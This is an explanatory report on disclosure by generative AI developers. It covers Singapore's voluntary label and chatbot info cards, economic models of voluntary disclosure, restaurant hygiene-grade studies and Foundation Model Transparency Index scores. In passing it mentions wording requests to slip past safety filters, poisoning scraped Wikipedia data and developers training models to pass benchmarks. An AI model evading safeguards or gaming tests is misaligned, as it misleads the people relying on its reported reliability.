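# Transparency of generative AI developers and its limits: business confidentiality, data ownership and misuse

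## What are developers of generative AI asked to disclose, and what may they withhold?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, computer code or other content using patterns it has learned from existing material. Governments and researchers ask the companies that build these systems to be transparent, which means publishing how they built and tested a model and where it fails. Most people who rely on a model cannot find this out for themselves. For example, a bank and its customers can see the answers that the chatbot on the bank's website gives, but not what went into making it.

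Singapore's government has drawn up a short list of what a company should publish. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and telecommunications regulator, included it in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* in May 2024. IMDA issued the framework with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it set up to develop tools for testing AI. The two bodies compare the disclosure they want to a food label, but they accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information.

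### How developers make a model, and who knows what

A developer is the company or group that trains a model. It first gathers training data and removes duplicates and unwanted material. For a language model, this data is a very large body of text, much of it copied from the web. During training, the model repeatedly predicts pieces of the data, and a program adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, according to the AI Verify Foundation's June 2023 discussion paper *Generative AI*.

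The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses those predictions to adjust the first model. Finally, the developer evaluates the result and releases it, either as a service on its own computers or as a file that others can download.

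An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, or red teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to make the model break its rules. Both give evidence about a model's reliability, meaning how consistently it gives correct and safe output in its intended use, including when people word the same request differently. A model that answers a legal question well nine times and invents a court case the tenth is capable but unreliable.

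Only the developer sees all of these stages. A deployer, meaning a business that builds a product on a developer's model or offers the model to end-users, knows its own customers and the filters it has added, but it knows only what the developer chooses to share about the training data and the tests. The end-user usually knows even less. This gap matters more for generative models than for older software because so many products are built on the same few models. A weakness in such a model can pass into every application built on it, as the AI Verify Foundation warned in 2023, and the developer may not foresee where it will do damage.

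Many developers already release a new model with a system card (or model card), a document that describes the model's intended use, test results, risks and safeguards. Each developer decides what to include. The 2023 paper called the information in these cards "at times incomplete" and proposed a common standard for it.

### The seven items on the label

The 2024 framework has nine parts, or "dimensions": accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. Disclosure takes up about a page of the third, between advice on building a model safely and advice on evaluating it.

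None of this is binding. The AI Verify Foundation calls the contents "practical suggestions" on its web page, and the list of items for the label begins with "may include". In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked how the government meant to audit AI models for compliance with the framework. In its reply, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) pointed to its guidelines and testing tools and committed to updating its policies as standards mature, but did not mention an audit.

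The list has seven items. The table applies them to an invented language model, Tern, from an invented company.

| Item | Entry on Tern's label | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Public web pages in 12 languages up to January 2026, licensed news archives and open computer code, minus duplicates and adult sites | Which languages and years the model should know best, and what broad kinds of source lie behind it |
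| Training infrastructure | 2,000 graphics processors for 60 days; about 2.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity | The scale of the effort and a rough idea of its environmental cost |
| Evaluation results | 88% on a general-knowledge benchmark in English, 67% in Malay; a red team of 20 people got forbidden answers in 4% of attempts | How well the model performs, for whom it performs worse, and how the safeguards hold up under attack |
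| Mitigations and safety measures | Fine-tuning on human ratings; a filter against instructions for self-harm | What the developer has done already, and so what a deployer still has to add |
| Risks and limitations | Invents references; makes more mistakes late in long conversations | Which output needs checking |
| Intended use | Drafting and summarising office documents; unsuitable for medical or credit decisions | Whether a planned product falls within what the developer had in mind |
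| User data protection | The company keeps conversations for 30 days and trains on them only with consent | What a user can safely type in |

The entries are most useful when read together. A clinic that wants an assistant for Malay-speaking patients should decide against the model after reading the line on intended use. A housing office that wants help with letters might go ahead, notice the gap between the two languages, and have staff read the Malay drafts before sending them.

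The clinic and the housing office also could not learn from Tern's label whether a particular newspaper's articles are in the training data, what questions the benchmark contains, or which wording triggers the filter. Tern's maker would still have done everything on the list, because IMDA and the foundation ask only for an "overview" of data, infrastructure and evaluations.

The other purpose of a standard label is to compare models, which works only where developers have run the same tests. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA admit that developers often haven't, because many evaluations need adapting to the particular model. They add that benchmarks and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. The test results that a deployer would most like to trust are therefore among the least reliable information on the label.

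### Other things that go by the name of transparency

A developer can release a model and still disclose little about how it was made. A developer of an open-weights model lets anyone download the trained parameters but need not publish the training data, code or method. The framework gives Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as examples. Open source, as IMDA and the foundation use the term, covers everything someone would need to retrain the model from scratch, including the original dataset. They note that even developers of models called "open-source" may leave out the methodology and the datasets. A developer that keeps its weights private, meanwhile, may publish a long system card.

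When a bank's system turns down a customer for a loan, the customer wants to know why, but a label describing the model in general does not explain an individual decision. Often the developer could not explain it either, because it is difficult to work out how large models arrive at their output. The framework lists this lack of interpretability among the unsolved research problems.

Marking pictures or video as AI-made belongs to a separate dimension, content provenance, which covers digital watermarks (signals hidden in a file) and cryptographic records of where a file came from and who edited it. These techniques help a viewer judge one piece of content but don't show how the developer built or tested the model.

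### The grounds for withholding

In the passage that introduces the label, IMDA and the foundation name two considerations to weigh against transparency: "safeguarding business and proprietary information" and "not allowing bad actors to game the system". They define neither phrase. Proprietary information normally means whatever a company owns and keeps from its competitors, and the law protects some of it as trade secrets. A little further on, they write that developers can adjust the level of detail to protect proprietary information, but they do not mention bad actors again there.

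"Game the system" could mean, for example, using knowledge of how a safety filter works to word a request that gets past it, or using knowledge of a benchmark's questions to train a model to pass. A footnote in the framework's chapter on data gives a more concrete case. If attackers know exactly when a developer copies pages from Wikipedia, they can insert falsehoods just beforehand, which end up in the training data even if Wikipedia's editors remove them soon afterwards. Publishing the collection schedule would help such attackers and hardly anyone else. But the label covers only the general kinds of source, and disclosing those would not necessarily help attackers much.

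Data ownership is not one of these two reasons. It comes up under the separate data dimension, as a question about what developers may use. There, IMDA and the foundation call personal data and copyright material "potentially contentious". Copyright owners want payment, licences and a right to opt out, because they fear competition from models trained on their work. Others argue that training does not copy the creative expression in a work, and that asking every owner for consent would be impractical. The two bodies recommend that policymakers encourage dialogue among the parties. The chapter does not ask developers to tell copyright owners whose works they used, and neither does the first item on the label, which covers an overview of the types of source.

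How much a developer should reveal also depends on who receives it. Four audiences recur in the debate: the public, deployers, outside evaluators (organisations other than the developer that test a model or review its safety evidence) and government. Giving each a different amount of detail is called tiered disclosure, which the framework begins to set out. The seven items are a baseline for everyone. IMDA and the foundation write that governments will need more than the public gets for models that pose potentially high risks, such as advanced models with implications for national security. They leave policymakers to decide where high risk begins, and they do not list what a government should receive. They discuss outside evaluators' independence, common test methods and a future accreditation system, but do not settle what a developer should let an evaluator see.

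### From the 2023 paper to the final text

The idea of a label first appeared in a June 2023 discussion paper that IMDA and the foundation wrote with Aicadium, a Singapore-based AI company. They described a "nutrition label" with four elements: capabilities, limitations and evaluation results; training datasets; mitigation measures; and intended and restricted uses. They also wanted developers to point out areas of uncertainty, which the later list does not mention. In that passage, the only reason they gave for limiting disclosure was to protect commercially sensitive information. Elsewhere, they suggested that guidelines might have developers disclose the use of copyrighted material in training data.

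The draft of 16 January 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), listed seven elements instead of the earlier four. The additions included training infrastructure and user data protection. The draft also added a mention of bad actors and dropped the suggestion about copyrighted material.

IMDA then invited comments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an international trade group of technology firms, objected to the strict definition of open source on two grounds (CCIA, 2024). Developers may have trained a model on data that they are "permitted to use but not to share", and they may need to restrict access to parts of a system to prevent illegal use. The Singaporean document had not listed the first reason, that the data belongs to someone else and the licence forbids sharing it. This is a strong argument against publishing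 a dataset but a much weaker one against describing it, which is all that the label involves.

The association also wanted IMDA to delete the passage on consent from copyright owners, since Singapore's Copyright Act already has an exception for computational data analysis. The final version of 30 May 2024 keeps the strict definition, though it treats open source as one end of a spectrum, and it keeps the copyright passage, with a few words added on remuneration and licensing. The label itself changed little. IMDA and the foundation now called the seven items a standard baseline for all models, and added that developers of customised or advanced models "can consider" disclosing more. They left the two considerations against transparency unchanged from the draft.

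### What Singapore has added since

The main additions date from 2026, and most concern deployers. In January, Singapore's government launched a separate framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework offers guidance to organisations that deploy such agents. IMDA updated it on 20 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records.

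Two documents of 20 July 2026 bear more directly on disclosure. One is a set of guidelines on personal data from Singapore's data protection authority, which are advisory but interpret a binding law, the Personal Data Protection Act. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that where an organisation needs people's consent to train a generative model on their data, its notice must expressly mention this use, and a general reference to "new product development" is not enough. This duty is narrow, but it is firmer than anything on the food label. The guidelines also cover data that developers scrape from the web and the re-use of data that people originally gave for other purposes, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026).

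The other document, IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, adapts the label for consumers. The regulator encourages deployers to publish a "chatbot info card" that answers four questions: what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA drew these questions from interviews with local users. Unlike the earlier label, the card leaves out training data and infrastructure and adds a channel for complaints. It should have at least one substantive statement under each heading. "We take safety seriously" does not count, but a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before important decisions does.

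IMDA's reasons for withholding have grown from two to four. The original two, proprietary information and security, now come with more guidance. For instance, if a safety measure gives a company a competitive advantage, the deployer should describe the protection and how well it has worked, but may withhold the details of its implementation. The first new reason is proportionality, which means that the effort of producing information should match its usefulness to the reader. The second is availability. A deployer that builds on another company's model need only disclose what it can reasonably obtain, and need not vouch for details it cannot verify, such as the developer's internal safety testing. IMDA says model providers should give deployers relevant and current information, but if they provide little, the card can meet the guidelines and still contain little about the underlying model.

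Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC are among the organisations that intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following twelve months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). This is a mild commitment, and in their statements in IMDA's *Annex*, all five companies welcome the approach but none promises to publish a card.

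Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, told Reuters in May 2026 that the government might begin with voluntary labels and see how effective they were "before deciding to take the next step" (*Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding 'nutrition labels'*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

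## Why would voluntary disclosure make models safer to use?

Publishing facts about a model does not change the model. When the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA write that food-label disclosure can improve safety "over time", they are relying on what people will do with the information. The argument has five steps, each of which could fail:

1. The developer knows things about its model that users do not. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, say that the leading laboratories have the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. This step assumes that the developer has run the relevant tests. A company that never tried its model in Malay has no results in Malay to publish.
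2. A standard label lets deployers compare models and match them to tasks. Besides common tests, which developers often lack, this requires tests that resemble the work the deployer has in mind. Without a standard, each seller picks the comparison that suits it, like the furnace salesman imagined by Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, whose chart shows that one particular furnace costs less over its lifetime.
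3. Buyers choose the more reliable model, or pay more for it. They must read the label, understand it, care about reliability as well as price and speed, and be able to change supplier.
4. Developers spend more on reliability in order to win those buyers. This assumes that the extra sales exceed the cost, and that a developer cannot raise its score more cheaply than it can improve its model.
5. Researchers and journalists compare the label with the model's behaviour and publicise errors. The label must be specific enough to be wrong, and outsiders need access to the model.

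### Why a developer might disclose without being told to

Buyers cannot compare models if developers withhold poor results. According to an economic argument known as unravelling, developers gain nothing by withholding them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981.

Suppose five developers know how reliable their models are, and the true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users know these five values but not which model has which, and they pay according to the reliability they expect. If no developer publishes its score, users expect every model to have the average reliability, 0.5. The developers at 0.9 and 0.7 can charge more by publishing, so they do. Users now know that a silent developer is one of the other three, whose average is 0.3, so the developer at 0.5 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 0.2, so the developer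 at 0.3 also publishes. Only the developer at 0.1 stays silent, and users can infer its score from its silence.

The result holds for any number of developers. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University teaching slides by Smith, gives a short proof. A developer stays silent only if its quality is below the value that users place on silence. But users set that value at the average quality of the silent developers, and the developers in a group cannot all be below the group's average, so no group of developers can stay silent.

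If AI developers behaved like this, governments would not need to make them disclose anything. A common format and a way to catch false claims would be enough. But the proof depends on four conditions: publishing costs nothing, what developers publish is true, users know that the developer has the information, and users draw the right conclusion when the developer withholds it.

### What makes silence pay

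In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when publishing information costs a company money, either because the company has to produce and check the information or because it loses business when competitors use it. The accounting paper *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* uses the second kind of cost to define proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows.

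If publishing costs a developer *c*, and the quality of many developers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, those below some cut-off quality *T* will stay silent. Users value a silent developer at the average quality of this group, *T*/2. A developer at the cut-off gets *T* − *c* if it publishes and *T*/2 if it does not. It must be indifferent between the two, so *T* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.2, the cut-off is therefore 0.4, and the bottom 40% of developers stay silent. Users value them all at 0.2. A developer with a quality of 0.35 would have only 0.15 left after the cost of publishing, so it stays silent. A developer with a quality of 0.5 would have 0.3 left, so it publishes. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. A modest cost is therefore enough to hide the models that users most need to know about, although users can still treat silence as a bad sign.

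Smith adds that developers as a group gain nothing from publishing in this model. Disclosure moves money from the worse developers to the better ones without changing the average, and they also pay the cost of publishing. Before learning their own results, they would all prefer to agree that nobody will publish. Publishing may still be better for society, because when a competitor learns how to make its own model safer, the company that published loses but everyone else benefits.

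Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, dropped a different condition in 1985. In his model, publishing is free, but some companies have no information and cannot prove it. A company with bad results can then stay silent and look like one that has no results.

Suppose that model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a quarter of developers have never tested their models. The developers that have tested theirs will publish the results only if quality is above a cut-off of one third. Those below the cut-off make up a third of three quarters, or a quarter of the market, and their average quality is one sixth. The untested developers make up another quarter, and their average is one half. A silent developer is equally likely to belong to either group, so users value its model at one third, the same as a developer at the cut-off would get by publishing. A developer that knows its model's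 quality is 0.1 can therefore stay silent and have the model valued at more than three times that.

In general, when a share *p* of developers is untested, the cut-off for publishing is √*p* / (1 + √*p*). Even if only 4% are untested, the worst sixth of the tested developers can withhold their results and pass as untested. Developers with above-average results always publish, however large the untested share.

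This seems to describe AI well, because testing is patchy and a developer can plausibly say that it has not looked into something. A label could make that excuse harder to use by having one entry for whether the developer ran each test and another for the result. To hide a bad result, a developer would then have to lie about whether it ran the test.

### How well the theory fits AI developers

Smith notes that Verrecchia's model is commonly criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure is the same for every company. In AI the cost probably varies, because the developers with the best models are likely to have the methods most worth copying.

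Suppose, in the example, that publishing is free for most developers but the best eighth lose 0.65 by doing it. The best eighth can then end up silent together with the worst three eighths, while the middle half publishes. Users value a silent developer at 0.375, the average of that mixed group. Even a developer with a perfect model would have only 0.35 left after publishing, which is less than it gets by staying silent, so it has no reason to publish. Users can no longer tell whether a silent developer is hiding a weakness or a valuable method.

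Silence about test results should count against a developer more than silence about training data, because test results are less useful to competitors. A recipe for cleaning training data could save a competitor months of work, while knowing the share of legal questions that a finished model gets wrong would help it much less. But AI developers have not disclosed everything that the simple theory predicts, even where the commercial cost looks low. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry and list both testing before release and the acquisition of data among the areas where information is lacking.

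Competition can also push the other way. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that attracts them. A company that reveals a large technical lead may persuade others to produce less, so it benefits from both the good news and the weaker competition. A company that reveals strong demand for a kind of product invites others to make it. An AI developer's high score could discourage a smaller company from competing, or it could show a large one that the approach works and is worth the investment.

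Claims that nobody can check cause a more basic problem. In all these models, a company can withhold a fact, but an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit stops it from lying. Without such a check, the developer at 0.1 in the first example would announce a 0.9. Users would learn to ignore all such announcements, and the developer that really had a 0.9 would gain nothing from announcing it. Some claims on an AI label can be checked. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it and compare the score with the published one. It is much harder for a deployer to confirm what data the developer used, or how often the developer's red team got past the safeguards.

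Companies also publish bad news, more often than the theory predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how many unfavourable profit forecasts companies issue. A company may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. AI developers have published unwelcome findings too. Bommasani and colleagues quote the system card for two OpenAI models of April 2025, in which the company said the models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Such a statement is hard to classify because it is both a warning about danger and evidence that the models are capable.

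### Whether people notice silence

Unravelling also needs users who become suspicious when a company says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a simple two-player game. The sender has a piece of information and decides whether to reveal it, and the receiver then acts on what the sender has or has not revealed. The experimenters also asked the players what they expected each other to do.

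Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on the results of their earlier choices.

In the earlier market, where publishing is free and every developer knows its own quality, the worst quarter of developers can stay silent if one third of users assume that a silent developer is average. Those users value the silent developers at 0.5, and the other users value them at 0.125. The overall average is 0.25, which is what a developer at the top of that quarter would get by publishing.

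Someone choosing a model probably gets little feedback. A deployer may choose one only every year or two, and may never learn whether a company that published nothing had something to hide. Large companies can hire specialists who know what a missing test result is likely to mean, but a clinic or a small shop usually can't. The advice to policymakers in a VoxEU column is to help customers understand "the sound of silence". A fixed list of items to disclose helps with this, because a line marked "not disclosed" is easier to notice than a topic missing from a long system card.

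### Evidence from restaurant kitchens

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants, which worked something like food labels. Health inspectors had scored the county's kitchens for years, but customers did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three evenings. A month later the county's board voted unanimously for the cards. From 16 January 1998, each restaurant received a card at its next inspection: an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Some cities in the county required restaurants to put the card in the window, while others, at least for some months, left it to the owner.

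Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used this difference to compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure. They had inspection scores and revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and hospital admissions for the whole of California from 1995 to 1999. Their estimates of what the cards changed were as follows:

| Outcome | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
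|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores. Where posting the cards became compulsory, an A raised an average restaurant's revenue by nearly $15,000 a year. A B raised revenue by about 0.7%, and a C lowered it by about 1%. Customers evidently cared about hygiene once they could see the grades, which gave owners a reason to improve it.

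Some of the rise in scores was not real, however. After the cards came in, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest mark for an A. Jin and Leslie suggest the most plausible explanation is that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

Restaurants' inspection scores rose nearly as much where posting grades was voluntary as where it was compulsory, as unravelling would predict. But Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for posting to become compulsory. Their revenue figures also suggest that customers did not penalise restaurants for leaving their grades unposted. In the voluntary cities, restaurants with a B or a C did not do measurably worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet, the confusion that Dye described.

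The fall in hospital admissions made the study famous, but it is the weakest of the three results. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grade cards, and that illness was already falling from a peak in 1994. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not change its grading policy, reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, they found the same apparent effect there, even though those counties had no new grades. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared once they used those counties for comparison and let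 food-borne illness follow a different trend from other digestive disorders.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to northern and central California, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such a spillover and found no significant evidence of one.

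Neither side can settle the matter with these data, because Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 of the relevant admissions a year and a few outbreaks account for most cases. In a working-paper version of their article, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader say the better research designs could miss even a substantial effect. The cards may have prevented some illness, but the hospital figures do not show it. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

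The dispute also shows how slowly outside scrutiny can work. Television reporters got the law changed within weeks because they could film a kitchen, but researchers took nearly 15 years to find the error in the illness result, partly because hospital records are hard to get. During that time, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

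Later work on restaurants suggests that how information is presented matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp began showing hygiene scores in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second. Likewise, a fact in the middle of a long system card may influence deployers much less than the same fact next to the button they click to buy access.

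### How far the restaurant results carry over

The most important difference is that public inspectors graded the restaurants, whereas an AI developer that fills in a food-style label chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. In cities where display was voluntary, restaurants chose only whether to show their grade. Even public inspectors are not always consistent. Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and concluded that differences between inspectors made New York's grades unreliable.

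Deployers also differ more in what they want from a model than diners do in what they want from a kitchen. Leslie made a similar point about health insurance plans in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Some customers want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price, so one grade would not suit both. He added that plans might change their behaviour to earn a good grade even if its criteria were poor. Something like this seems to have happened with report cards for heart surgery. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study which concluded that the cards had left society worse off because of how hospitals selected their patients. An AI developer could similarly train its model for the tests on the label and neglect tasks the tests leave out.

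Information does not always improve quality. Jin and Leslie cite a 1998 study of a free service that told American parents about the quality and prices of local child care. The quality of care was no better where the service existed. Overall, the restaurant studies give fair support to the idea that buyers respond to a simple, trustworthy grade and that sellers then try to improve their grades, but much less to the idea that the product becomes safer. They do not test labels that sellers write for themselves.

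### What concealed knowledge has cost in other industries

Bommasani and colleagues use two historical cases to argue that companies' private knowledge of risk matters to the public. In one, studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But one executive wrote that "doubt is our product", and in public the companies stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies.

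The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a line on each cigarette packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Much of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, which four large companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general in 1998. The estimated payments over the first 25 years were $200 billion to $240 billion.

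In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the energy industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible damage around the world. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

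These cases show that concealment can be very harmful, but they are awkward evidence for voluntary disclosure because both industries were free to publish what they knew and did not. Unravelling depends on customers choosing one company over another, which doesn't help much when every company's product has the same danger. A cigarette maker that published its cancer research would have given smokers a reason to quit as well as a reason to change brands. The same might apply to weaknesses that all AI models share. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

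They call transparency "necessary but insufficient" for consumers to make informed decisions, and they want independent bodies to check what companies say. They also say that a company that had published its safety practices, and had someone else verify them, would be better protected if a customer sued. The economic models above leave out this benefit to the developer.

Outside researchers can test an AI model once it is on sale, much as outsiders discovered that smoking kills by counting deaths among smokers, without needing the tobacco companies' files. But researchers cannot test a model before its release, or see failures that the developer found in its own tests and did not disclose.

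## How much do developers disclose when they are free to choose?

The most detailed measurement comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular count of what large AI companies publish. In the index, a "foundation model" is a large model on which others build products. Researchers, most of them at Stanford University, launched the index in October 2023. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, thought at the time that companies were becoming less transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). As of early December 2026, the team had published three editions, the latest in December 2025.

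### How the index works

The researchers score each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and give one point for each "yes". In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. For example, the researchers check whether the company named its five largest sources of licensed data, and whether it published the results of its risk tests when it released the model.

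For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to fill in a report covering all 100 questions, and seven did. For six others that seemed too important to leave out, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could object or publish more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

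A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. A company that writes its own report can publish facts no outsider could have found, and a company that declines to write one may be more secretive anyway.

Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the team did not score them. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

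### The three editions

The table shows the scores of the 13 companies in the latest edition. The averages in the last row cover every developer in that year's edition, including some that the team no longer scores.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
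| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| Average of all developers | 37 | 58 | 40.69 | |

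In 2023 the researchers chose ten developers and scored them using only public documents. The average was 37 points, and the highest score was 54. For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen developers did, and the average rose to 58.

Much of this rise came from new information. On average, each developer answered 16.6 questions on which it had previously published nothing. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, raised its score from 25 to 75 for the same model, so it could evidently have published much more earlier. OpenAI, also scored on the same model as before, gained one point.

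In 2025 the average score on the index was 40.69, which Wan and colleagues report as 40 and the index's website as 41. IBM's score of 95, the highest in any edition, pulled the average up. OpenAI had the median score, 35.

### Why the fall from 58 to 40 is not a clean comparison

The researchers announced the latest results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). But they had changed which companies they assessed, what they asked and who wrote some of the reports, all at the same time.

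Most of the 17-point fall in the average score between the 2024 and 2025 editions comes from a change in which companies were included. Five developers that averaged 63 points in 2024 are missing from the 2025 edition, and the four that joined averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from 55 to 49.

The team also kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, reworking 36 and writing 55 new ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few questions became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by saying they lack a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. Of the nine companies in both editions,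 Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the decline is real, though, because companies stopped publishing certain facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had said that it used 16,000 processors of a certain type, but for its newer model, Llama 4, it gave only the type and the total hours of processing, and it did not publish a technical report.

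By contrast, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16 under the stricter questions. The index is reasonable evidence that Meta, OpenAI and Mistral disclose less than they did, but weak evidence that the whole industry does.

### What companies publish and what they keep back

Wan and colleagues group most of the questions into 15 subjects. These are the highest and lowest averages, with three from the middle:

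| Subject | Average score | Example of what earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for businesses and users | 75% | Advice to deployers on responsible use |
| Release of the model | 69% | A log of changes between versions |
| Rules for users | 69% | A list of forbidden uses |
| Abilities | 40% | Test results, published at release |
| Risks | 32% | Results of risk tests, published at release |
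| How the company obtained its data | 31% | Names of the largest licensed sources |
| Impact | 29% | The main products that use the model |
| Computing power | 26% | Energy used in the final training run |
| How people use the model | 25% | Statistics on use by country |
| Properties of the data | 15% | Share of each language |

Companies are most open about information that customers need to use the product or that protects the company. For example, all 13 publish terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

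Developers are also much more willing to publish evidence of what a model can do than of what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of ability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results of risk tests at release. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only three gave evidence of how well these worked. No company adequately reported how much of the test material was also in the model's training data, which makes the ability scores hard to trust.

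IBM is the only company that names the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage the others from doing so. Ten of the 13 companies publish nothing about the environmental impact of training, and companies disclose least about computing power for the models that probably used the most. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies already know how much computing power they used and could publish the figure immediately. She quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that his company wanted to be "extremely transparent".

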